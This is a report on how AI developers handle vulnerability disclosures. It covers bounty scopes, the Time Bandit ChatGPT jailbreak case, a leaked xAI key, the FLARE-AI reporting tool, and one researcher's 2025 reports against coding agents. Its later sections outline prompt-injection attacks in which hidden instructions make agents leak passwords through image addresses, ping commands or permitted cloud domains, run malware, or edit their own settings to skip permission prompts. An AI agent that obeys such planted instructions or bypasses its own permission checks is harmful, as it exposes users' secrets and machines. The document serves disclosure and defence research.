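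Nobody seems to have studied who reads these messages. Piao and colleagues leave the question to future research, but offer what they call a "provocative simplification" in which software engineers receive ordinary bugs and data scientists receive AI ones. If so, the data scientists would have to work out what "patching" a model means, which might be retraining it. The messages could equally go to a support agent or someone on a policy team. Who receives them matters because a company can truthfully say it welcomes jailbreak reports even if the recipients have no authority to change the model.

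Formal programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd also give each report a status, so a researcher whose report is rejected still learns that it has been closed and usually why. A back channel such as a feedback form may give her nothing to refer to when she follows up.

Anthropic's instructions show how confusing reporting can be. In its public bounty rules, Anthropic tells people to send jailbreaks to an address for model bugs, but on its voluntary commitments page, it directs users to send them to its user safety address. Its public form for universal jailbreaks covers only biological threats, so someone with a jailbreak that produces fraudulent invoices has two addresses to choose from.

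### Promised response times and legal protection

Companies that mention AI in their policies also tend to promise researchers more. Piao and colleagues found commitments about response times in 65% of these policies, against 31% of policies that don't mention AI. Safe harbour, which offers researchers legal protection, appeared in 67% and 18% respectively. The difference presumably comes from having an experienced security team, which makes a company more likely both to write a fuller policy and to have thought about AI, rather than from mentioning AI itself.

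Since only 48 policies mention AI, the higher percentages describe a small part of the industry. Of all 264 companies, roughly 68 (26%) make some commitment on response times and roughly 54 (20%) offer a safe harbour. Some of the response-time commitments are weak. They range from fixed limits such as 90 days to a promise to reply "as soon as possible".

The protections may not cover out-of-scope flaws. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but its bounty rules give no separate deadline for jailbreaks sent by email. Its safe harbour covers people who research and disclose "vulnerabilities" in accordance with the policy, so a cautious researcher might wonder whether it protects her work on a jailbreak that the policy excludes. OpenAI dealt with this better in an older version of its Bugcrowd rules, which offered no payment for jailbreaks but explicitly extended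 safe harbour to research on model issues.

Companies that pay for AI flaws generally don't pay less for them than for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that publish reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI flaws as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The top reward for an AI flaw was never higher than the top reward for an ordinary one. A researcher's income therefore depends much more on whether her finding is in scope than on how the company prices AI flaws.

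### The large developers since August 2025

Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", the companies that did most to encourage AI reports and explain how they judge them. Google still excluded jailbreaks, and it had a separate programme for abuse of its products on the grounds that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features".

Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine how it judged and paid for reports. It published a severity table specifically for AI flaws. Its wording could still exclude a lot. For example, one category covered inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which would not fit an attack that works one time in five.

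Meta's policy listed factors that reduce a payment, such as an attack that gives only limited internal access. In the Future of Life Institute's records from June 2026, Google's programme was still open to AI reports, Meta's took only privacy and security issues, and xAI's excluded model behaviour.

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne, replaced the programme's rules with a closure notice (Anthropic, 2026) and sent researchers to a public bounty. The old rules had excluded adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. The new ones exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can now be paid for finding ordinary security flaws, but the boundary between security and model behaviour is much the same.

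Prompt injection isn't among the new exclusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection attacks that used hidden instructions to steal passwords and other secrets through AI coding tools. For reports of these attacks, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub (which Microsoft owns) paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published a notice or obtained a CVE number. Under its current rules, Anthropic also pays $100 for a report that leads only to a change in its documentation.

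Anthropic now has separate paid or dedicated routes for reporting jailbreaks that involve the dangers it worries about most. Researchers who want to join its private programme for biological jailbreaks must apply and sign an NDA, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Neither programme covers jailbreaks that produce other harmful content, such as detailed advice on stalking.

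OpenAI has changed its policy the most since the study. In August 2025 it was still in the back-channel group. It treated problems in model responses as "strictly out of scope" and provided a feedback form for reporting them. In March 2026 it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts reports of hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent or leak the user's data, which is close to what the student found. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents and leaks of proprietary information about how its models reason.

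OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who chooses the wrong programme shouldn't have to start again. This could solve one of the problems with a back channel if the teams do it reliably. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and have specific remedies, so the old argument about what engineers can fix still affects what it accepts.

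Jailbreaks remain out of scope in the new programme, although OpenAI runs occasional private competitions for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applications were open for three weeks, so someone who found such a prompt by chance in November would have been too late to apply.

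The safety programme also pays far less than the security one. Its top reward at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and required a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem with clear recommended remedies. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November. An exceptional critical vulnerability can now earn a base payment of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the safety programme's maximum at launch. Some gap makes sense, since a break-in to OpenAI's servers could expose millions of people's conversations at once. But a researcher who is good at both kinds of work now has a strong financial reason to look for conventional vulnerabilities.

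Researchers with a jailbreak that the developer won't pay for can try a third party. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, has a category for jailbreaks that affect only a model's output, according to its *Program Scope*. Its listed rewards start at $500 and reach $15,000 for severe findings.

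## The Time Bandit report and the search for a working inbox

OpenAI's bug bounty had excluded jailbreaks since it opened in April 2023, as SC Media noted in *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, found one he thought was too dangerous to ignore. It got ChatGPT to give detailed instructions on making weapons, on nuclear topics and on writing malware. He spent weeks looking for someone at OpenAI who would read his report, and got through only after a news site sent him to CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

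### Weeks of trying to reach OpenAI

Most of the public record of Kuszmar's search comes from BleepingComputer's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, which draws on an interview with him. He found the jailbreak, now known as Time Bandit, by accident while studying how the model makes decisions. He contacted OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German site heise online. He couldn't reach anyone there, and the only direction he received was to file a report on Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty.

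Kuszmar decided against Bugcrowd because he considered the flaw, and the information it could reveal, too sensitive to give to a third party. He later gave his findings to CERT/CC, which is also a third party. But CERT/CC is a university centre that coordinates disclosures for the public, which makes it easier to trust with weapons instructions than a company that sorts reports for paying clients. His report would probably have failed on Bugcrowd anyway, since a reviewer who followed OpenAI's rules could have closed it without anyone at OpenAI seeing it.

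He then contacted CISA, the FBI and other US government agencies, but none of them helped. CISA sponsors CERT/CC, so a CISA employee could have solved his problem by sending him a link. "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death," he told BleepingComputer.

In December BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf and got no response either. Press addresses had been easy to find in Jones's test, but having one didn't help here. The site then referred Kuszmar to VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), CERT/CC's online system for handling reports.

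CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its notice 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Kuszmar found the jailbreak in November, so OpenAI heard about it from CERT/CC between 16 and 45 days after he found it. His account of the earlier attempts to contact OpenAI gives no exact dates, and OpenAI has not published its own account. BleepingComputer's failed attempt is better evidence because the site contacted OpenAI directly, although OpenAI had at most about two weeks to answer before CERT/CC took over.

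### "Mitigated", but still working

OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). But in CERT/CC's own tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt with a notice that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. BleepingComputer's tests just before publication had the same result, and SC Media reported that the jailbreak still worked on the morning of 30 January.

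OpenAI had apparently added a mitigation that recognised the prompt but didn't reliably stop the answer. BleepingComputer acknowledged there might be others it didn't know about. It also learned that OpenAI was still working on this jailbreak and others but couldn't commit to fully patching them by a set date. By the definitions used earlier, OpenAI had accepted the report but not fixed the flaw.

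OpenAI began its statement, "It is very important to us that we develop our models safely." The company thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. It didn't explain in the statement why he had been unable to reach anyone.

BleepingComputer received almost the same text, with "the researcher" in place of "you". In the section for companies' formal responses, CERT/CC's notice lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement. OpenAI's communications staff may have written the reply while its security team never filled in the form, or the omission may be a clerical error.

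### What CERT/CC can do that a lone reporter can't

CERT/CC confirms to reporters that their report arrived and shows them its status, and Kuszmar got nothing like this from OpenAI. CERT/CC's *Submitting a case* explains that someone who fills in its form gets an email with a tracking number and can see the report marked "Pending" while coordinators decide whether to take the case. They can post questions on the report during this stage.

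The coordinators then try to verify the claim. A company that hears from a stranger about a dangerous chatbot has to work out whether the stranger is competent, mistaken or unwell, but it can skip most of that if CERT/CC has reproduced the problem. CERT/CC may turn down even a valid report, for example because the flaw isn't severe or the staff don't have time.

If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the company and starts planning publication. VINCE puts the reporter, the coordinator and all the affected companies in one shared space. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, this makes it easier for companies to communicate and reduces the need for a coordinator to moderate. An engineer with a question about a step in a test can ask the person who ran it.

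The deadline is probably the most important difference. CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, whether or not there is a fix. If the company doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn other companies that build on the product, and publishes anyway. A company can reasonably expect nothing to happen if it ignores an email from Kuszmar, but ignoring CERT/CC leads to a public notice that names it.

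A lone researcher can also set a deadline, but it is much harder to enforce for a jailbreak. To convince the public that the jailbreak is serious, he might have to show the weapons instructions, which would be irresponsible and could get his account banned. CERT/CC can just state that it reproduced the problem. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that without responsible, qualified disclosure, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they have to publish them to force companies to act. It describes 45 days as already tough for a large organisation and says a shorter deadline probably wouldn't help.

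This argument works better for ordinary software than for a hosted chatbot. When CERT/CC publishes a notice about an unpatched flaw in a router, the owner can switch off the faulty feature. ChatGPT's users couldn't do anything about Time Bandit and mostly weren't its potential victims. Publishing a general outline of the jailbreak while it still worked put pressure on OpenAI, but it also helped anyone who wanted to try it. CERT/CC can change the timing for especially serious threats, but it kept to the usual 45 days here.

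CERT/CC normally shows the company and the reporter a draft of its notice one to two weeks before publication. It prints the company's statement even if the company disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, and credits the reporter unless he asks it not to. It can also assign a CVE number if the company cannot or will not. The reporter can publish his own findings at any time, but CERT/CC decides what appears in its notice.

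### Two jailbreaks that worked almost everywhere

Kuszmar had also tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini, where it worked to a limited degree. CERT/CC's January notice covered only OpenAI. Its next notice on jailbreaks, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes one jailbreak reported by Kuszmar and another reported by Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar's affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI.

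The table shows when CERT/CC told each company and how long the company then had before publication on 25 April 2025.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
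| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, has no entry. CERT/CC notified X 33 days after it notified OpenAI and didn't say why. It may have struggled to find a contact or tested Grok later than the others. Either way, coordination didn't give every company the same amount of time to respond.

Counting the blank entries would probably overstate how many companies ignored the report. Only one of the seven companies has a printed statement, but CERT/CC wrote elsewhere in the notice that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It didn't name them, so readers can't tell which of the eight services had improved. The Time Bandit notice similarly included a statement from OpenAI in the text but not in the form.

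Even so, the notice shows how a coordinator helps. Without one, Kuszmar would have had to find seven or eight inboxes, including the one at OpenAI that he had failed to find a few months earlier. A company looking only at its own reports would see just another jailbreak, but CERT/CC could see that nearly identical wording worked on every affected service, which it took as a sign of a "systemic weakness".

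CERT/CC called the two jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", and a company might understandably agree. A jailbreak produces text for one person, who may be able to find something similar elsewhere, and a security team has to weigh it against flaws that expose customers' data. Neither of CERT/CC's two notices lists a CVE number, which fits the CVE programme's focus on damage to data and systems.

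DeepSeek made roughly this argument. It called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said that the internal settings the model seemed to have revealed were hallucinations, so no information had leaked. If DeepSeek was right about that, its staff triaged the report properly. They took three weeks to investigate it, reject the more alarming interpretation and promise to keep improving the model's protections.

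But the low ranking is less convincing when the same jailbreak works everywhere. If one company blocks it, someone who wants phishing emails or malware can use the same wording with a competitor, so the fix does little for the public. Each company can then reasonably give the fix low priority, and the jailbreak keeps working somewhere. The fix is worth much more if most companies make it at about the same time. CERT/CC gave them a reason to do so by setting a common publication date, although it could have rejected these reports under its policy of sometimes declining low-severity cases.

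### A leaked key at xAI

Conventional security reports can go unanswered too. On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked passwords and keys, found a key to the systems of xAI, the maker of Grok. An xAI employee had included it in public code. GitGuardian's automated system emailed the employee, as it does for every such leak, but nobody followed up.

Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security firm Seralys posted on LinkedIn that he had obtained an xAI key, and tagged GitGuardian. GitGuardian found that the key still worked. It gave access to unreleased and private models, one of which had "spacex" in its name. A GitGuardian researcher told Krebs on Security (2025) that xAI seemed to have trained some of them further on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

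GitGuardian then looked for somebody to tell. xAI's website had no security.txt file, and its security page was mostly about how it protects users' data. The social network X, which had the same owner, had one, but it had expired in January 2024 and pointed to a HackerOne programme. After a few hours GitGuardian found a safety address and wrote to it on 30 April. xAI replied 12 hours later and asked GitGuardian to submit the report through HackerOne so that xAI could analyse it and give credit.

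A few hours later, the code disappeared from public view and xAI revoked the key, without telling GitGuardian. If GitGuardian had followed the instructions, it might have filled in a bounty form and then learned that its report was invalid because the key no longer worked. GitGuardian argues that large companies shouldn't use a bounty platform in place of a security response team, since the platform's own sorting can add hours or days.

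That criticism is fair, but xAI fixed the problem less than a day after GitGuardian's email. The key stayed valid for 59 days after the first alert, mostly before that email, because the automated message went only to the employee who had leaked the key, who may have missed it or not understood how much access the key gave. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, so it has some interest in emphasising xAI's failings, and the Krebs on Security account also relies on a GitGuardian researcher for the date of the first alert.

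Kuszmar and GitGuardian were both referred to a bounty platform, but their reports fared very differently. Anyone at xAI who understood GitGuardian's email knew what to do, because a leaked key is clearly a problem and revoking it takes minutes. An OpenAI employee who read Kuszmar's message would have had to decide whether a jailbreak counted as a security problem and which team could do anything about it. Two cases at two companies aren't enough to establish that this difference explains the outcomes, but it fits the pattern in companies' policies, which accept reports of leaks much more readily than reports of jailbreaks.

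### One form for many recipients

GitGuardian said it had disclosed 24 critical vulnerabilities in the previous six months, yet it still needed hours to find an address. Most people who notice an AI flaw have never reported one before. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting site that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, is the most developed attempt to make this stage easier. They based its design on their survey of twelve reporting systems. The table compares seven of those systems with FLARE-AI.

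| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
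| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The US non-profit MITRE runs MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

CERT/CC, which finally got Kuszmar's report to OpenAI, requires more than three times as many answers as OpenAI's Bugcrowd form does. The extra effort may be worthwhile for a serious flaw, but it will put off someone who has noticed something odd and has ten minutes to spare.

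Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to a reporter who works for a competitor, or who broke a chatbot's terms of use while testing it. But anonymity can also make a flaw harder to reproduce, since the recipient may be unable to ask for missing details.

Eight of the twelve coordinate with other organisations, but this is probably less useful than it sounds, because three of the eight are the developers' own forms, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Several of the survey's authors work for organisations whose forms it covers, including CERT/CC and Google, so they had inside knowledge but weren't disinterested. The Anthropic row appears to describe the unpaid programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026, so part of the survey was out of date before FLARE-AI launched.

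Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, four for coordination bodies and three for bounty platforms. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI compromises by requiring six fields and offering up to 30, showing each question only where it applies. Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgent it is. Of the twelve existing systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked about this.

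The student who found that an AI assistant would follow hidden instructions could report the flaw through FLARE-AI. She would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last one, the site would direct her to the appropriate authorities and not accept the report, since possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. Only one of the twelve existing systems gave any guidance on this.

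Her answers are no, yes and no, so the form asks her how an attacker might use the flaw. Once she names the assistant, the site suggests sending the report to the assistant's developer and to any security bodies and databases for which it may be relevant. She can change that list. The site then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read, and sends it through their systems or to their official email addresses. She can also download the report without sending it. By default, the site doesn't keep a copy, so an attacker who broke in wouldn't find a store of unfixed flaws.

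If she includes CERT/CC, her report goes into VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it warrants action. They can also look for the same weakness in other products.

### How much of it works

The paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but very little of this routing was live when Zhu and colleagues launched the demo. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. For the rest, the student would get a list of suggested recipients and a report file, and she would have to send the file herself. This would still save her a lot of typing. The site also has a directory of 15 reporting systems that explains when to use each.

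As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly announced full routing. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues left for future research.

The directory alone might have saved Kuszmar several weeks, since he learned about VINCE from a news site after trying the FBI. But a form couldn't have reproduced the jailbreak for OpenAI or reminded the company of an approaching deadline. In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a central organisation to coordinate and triage reports. FLARE-AI automates much of the sending, but it still needs people at bodies such as CERT/CC to check claims and chase companies that don't answer.

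Making reports easier to send could also make them harder to answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned in Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026) that schemes like this have to manage a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious. Sending one report to twelve organisations saves the reporter a day, but all twelve then have to triage it. That extra work is worthwhile for a jailbreak that works on eight services, but not for a report based on a misunderstanding.

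Chowdhury also thinks such schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of the flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI team, who advised on the bill, told Knight that it would give developers an incentive to deal with flaws. This seems more plausible if the public, and not only officials, can see which reports are still open.

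The US government is also setting up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities using AI. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about it were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

Even someone who knows whom to contact about a flaw may not get it fixed. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many of the largest developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Gleave says the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a problem is, set their own timelines for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any given finding.

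## One researcher's reports to a dozen makers of coding agents

Johann Rehberger's work in 2025 allows a fairer comparison of how companies handle reports than the jailbreak at OpenAI and the leaked key at xAI, because he reported similar flaws to many companies within a few months. Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, tested coding agents, which are AI systems that read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. He announced in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), on his blog Embrace The Red, that every agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities and that he had reported them all to the makers. Many makers fixed them quickly, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. He published the details that August in 29 posts, which he lists in the blog's *Wrap Up*.

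Almost all the attacks start with a prompt injection in a file or bug report that a programmer asks the agent to look at. Some agents would display an image from any web address, so an attacker could get them to put a password in the address, which the attacker could read in the server's logs. Others would download and run malware, or edit their own settings to run commands without permission. These flaws are threats to data and computers, and companies' published rules nearly always cover such threats.

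### About half the flaws were fixed before publication

The table covers 23 of the posts, which concern 13 products from ten makers. It leaves out the posts on Manus and Cline, two more posts on Windsurf, one on research agents and one on a demonstration virus. Dates are in 2025 unless marked otherwise.

| Maker and product | Posts | Reported | First reply | Fixed | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
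| Anthropic, Claude Code | 1 | 26 May | Quick, no date | 6 June | Fixed |
| Anthropic, file server | 1 | 1 June | No date | 1 July | Fixed |
| Cursor | 1 | 30 June | No date | 7 July, released 29 July | Fixed |
| Sourcegraph, Amp | 3 | 14 June, early July | No date | Quickly, no dates | Fixed |
| GitHub, Copilot | 1 | 29 June | No date | 12 August | Fixed |
| Amazon, Q Developer | 3 | 4 and 5 July | No date | 17 July to 8 August | Fixed |
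| Amazon, Kiro | 1 | 15 July | No date | By 5 August | Fixed |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 1 | October 2024 | None recorded | No | Open, no update |
| OpenAI, Codex | 1 | 10 June | Same day | No | Closed as "Not Applicable" |
| Google, Jules | 3 | 21 May to 1 June | Within days for one report | Not fully | Open, no timetable |
| Cognition, Devin | 3 | 6 April | Within days | None reported | Follow-ups unanswered |
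| All Hands AI, OpenHands | 2 | 13 March | 30 March | None reported | Reply on publication day |
| Windsurf | 2 | 30 May | Within days | No | Follow-ups unanswered |

Rehberger gives too few exact dates for first replies to calculate a median response time from the table. Some fix dates come from other records. CVELogic's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) dates the Copilot notice to 12 August, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 1 July for the file server, which connects Claude to folders on a user's computer.

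All ten makers replied to Rehberger at some point, and he records a reply about every product except ChatGPT. By the time he published, they had fixed the flaws in 7 of the 13 products (54%), or the flaws described in 11 of his 23 posts (48%). Counting by post gives more weight to products with several posts, such as Devin, whose three posts all come from reports he sent on 6 April.

Eight of the eleven fixes have usable dates. Their median time to fix was about 27 days, counting until users could get the fix and using the later date where accounts differ. Using the earliest available dates, it was 15 days. Rehberger says the other three fixes, all for Amp, were quick, so the true median is probably a little lower. The slowest dated fix took 44 days, about half the customary 90.

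These figures probably make the industry look better at fixing flaws than it is. All the unfixed flaws in the table come from reports sent by 10 June, while nine of the eleven fixed ones come from reports sent on or after 14 June. A researcher who gives companies about 90 days can publish a July report in August only if the company has already fixed the flaw or refused to. If Rehberger had other July reports still open, he would have had good reason to leave them out. Of the 14 posts based on reports sent by 10 June, only two describe fixed flaws, and both concern Anthropic.

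Rehberger is also better placed to get a response than most people who report flaws. He sent working demonstrations, suggested fixes and kept asking for updates, and companies knew he had a blog. The student with the calendar attack would probably have had a harder time.

### Companies that replied once and then stopped

Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's Devin reports within a few days, then left his questions about a fix and a publication date unanswered for over 120 days, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. He had shown that a malicious web page could get Devin to install malware. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, he got Devin to put its files on the public internet with a tool meant for showing users unfinished websites.

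Rehberger also tried to leak data through the link previews that Slack, a workplace chat service, loads automatically. He reports in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* that this failed, apparently because Cognition had switched the previews off for Devin's messages. Someone at Cognition had probably thought about data leaks, though that person may never have seen his report.

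Rehberger's most detailed timeline is for OpenHands, in Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*. He reported the flaw privately on 13 March through the project's GitHub security page. He followed up a week later and got no reply. On 30 March he opened a public ticket saying that nobody was triaging security reports, and someone confirmed that the team would look at his. He got no reply to further messages in June and July, and published on 9 August. All Hands AI replied that day, though Rehberger thought this might have been because of an email he had sent by another route the day before.

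The public ticket got a reply after the private report had gone unanswered for 17 days, but it didn't lead to a fix. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* gives almost the same dates for a second flaw, which let a web page take control of the machine running the agent.

Windsurf acknowledged all of Rehberger's findings a few days after he sent them on 30 May, but answered none of his later questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. Cognition's agreement to buy Windsurf in July may partly explain the silence. But Windsurf did give the security company Tenable a technical answer about another prompt injection. It said that a feature asking users whether they trust a project's authors "somewhat mitigated" the problem, according to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*. So Windsurf had someone who could assess such a report, at least when a well-known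 security company sent it.

### Reports that OpenAI and Google closed

OpenAI rejected the Codex report the same day, faster than any other dated decision in the table. Codex has no internet access by default, but users can allow it to reach a preset list of 71 domains from which programmers commonly download software. The list included azure.com, where anyone can rent a server from Microsoft. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger put malicious instructions in a bug report and used a rented azure.com server to control the machine running Codex.

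Users who choose a short list over unrestricted internet access presumably expect the list to keep attackers out. OpenAI could argue that users had to turn on internet access and that it clearly warned them of the risks in its documentation. But OpenAI also asked there for feedback on the list, and Rehberger says it had not acted on his.

He had reported much the same mistake in ChatGPT in October 2024. OpenAI had restricted the addresses ChatGPT could send data to, but the permitted ones included part of windows.net, where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows how a malicious document could use this to steal a person's past conversations. OpenAI was making relevant changes by mid-2025, but didn't answer his repeated questions before he published. He left the exact attack text out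 of the post because the attack still worked.

An earlier case suggests that a fuller demonstration can change how OpenAI classifies a report. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue. The next month he showed how such a memory could make ChatGPT keep sending a user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, according to the timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Anthropic closed one of his reports in a similar way in October 2025.

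Google classified one of the Jules reports as an "abuse risk" within days, then closed it on 13 June because its team was already tracking the problem. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* says Google didn't answer the researcher's questions about when a fix would come. Before publication, Google asked to see drafts of his posts. He sent them, but Google gave him no update on the flaws (Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*).

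"Already tracking" can be a good reason to close a report, and Microsoft and Anthropic gave it too. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reproduced the Copilot attack, asked follow-up questions and told Rehberger that it would release a patch by August, which it did. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with finding the same flaw and says Ari Marzuk seems to have found it too. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* says Elad Beber had reported the file-server flaw to Anthropic first. The companies had therefore known about the flaws for longer than the 44 and 30 days they took to fix them after Rehberger's reports.

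### Identical flaws, different results

Claude Code and Amazon Q had nearly the same flaw. Each asked for permission before running most commands but ran a few that its maker considered harmless without asking, including "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could get the agent to ping an address containing a password, then read the password from the resulting request. Anthropic rated this 7.1 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in 11 days (Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*). Amazon fixed the flaw in Amazon Q in 24 days.

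Companies were less consistent in fixing the image leak. Sourcegraph quickly fixed it in Amp, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, and Cursor fixed a version that used images inside diagrams. It still worked in Jules when Rehberger published, and neither Cognition nor All Hands AI had told him of a fix. He considers the leak one of the most common flaws in AI products and fairly easy to repair, for example by loading images only from trusted sites.

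Companies also disagreed about who should deal with invisible text, which is made of special characters that don't appear on screen but that many models can read as instructions. Rehberger had told all the major model makers about the problem, most of them at least 16 months earlier. As far as he knew, only OpenAI had dealt with it in its models or API. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* that Anthropic didn't intend to, so the job fell to companies that build products on Claude.

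Sourcegraph and Amazon both did that job. Sourcegraph seems to have filtered the characters out before they reached the model (Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*). Google makes both Jules and the Gemini model behind it, so it couldn't leave the problem to another company. It accepted Rehberger's report about Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024, but Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* showed that the trick still worked in Jules on 15 August 2025. OpenAI has handled this problem better than its record on Codex would suggest.

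Researchers at the University of Cambridge had already sent similar findings to many companies at once. In their 2021 paper *Bad Characters*, Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues used invisible and lookalike characters to mislead language systems such as translators and filters for abusive text. Boucher and Anderson then found that characters that change the order of displayed text could make malicious code look harmless to a human reviewer. They told 19 software suppliers about this problem, known as Trojan Source, during a 99-day embargo. All 19 confirmed receipt, but only nine committed to a patch. *Talking Trojan*, their 2022 study of the disclosure, reports that the attack on language systems drew a weaker response. Nearly all the companies in both the Trojan Source disclosure and Rehberger's acknowledged the report, and about half acted on it.

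### What might explain the difference

Of the ten makers in the table, Anthropic, Cursor, Sourcegraph, GitHub and Amazon fixed every flaw listed for them, and the other five fully fixed none. This suggests that whether a flaw gets fixed depends more on the company than on the flaw. Ten companies are too few to establish why, but their records are evidence against some obvious explanations.

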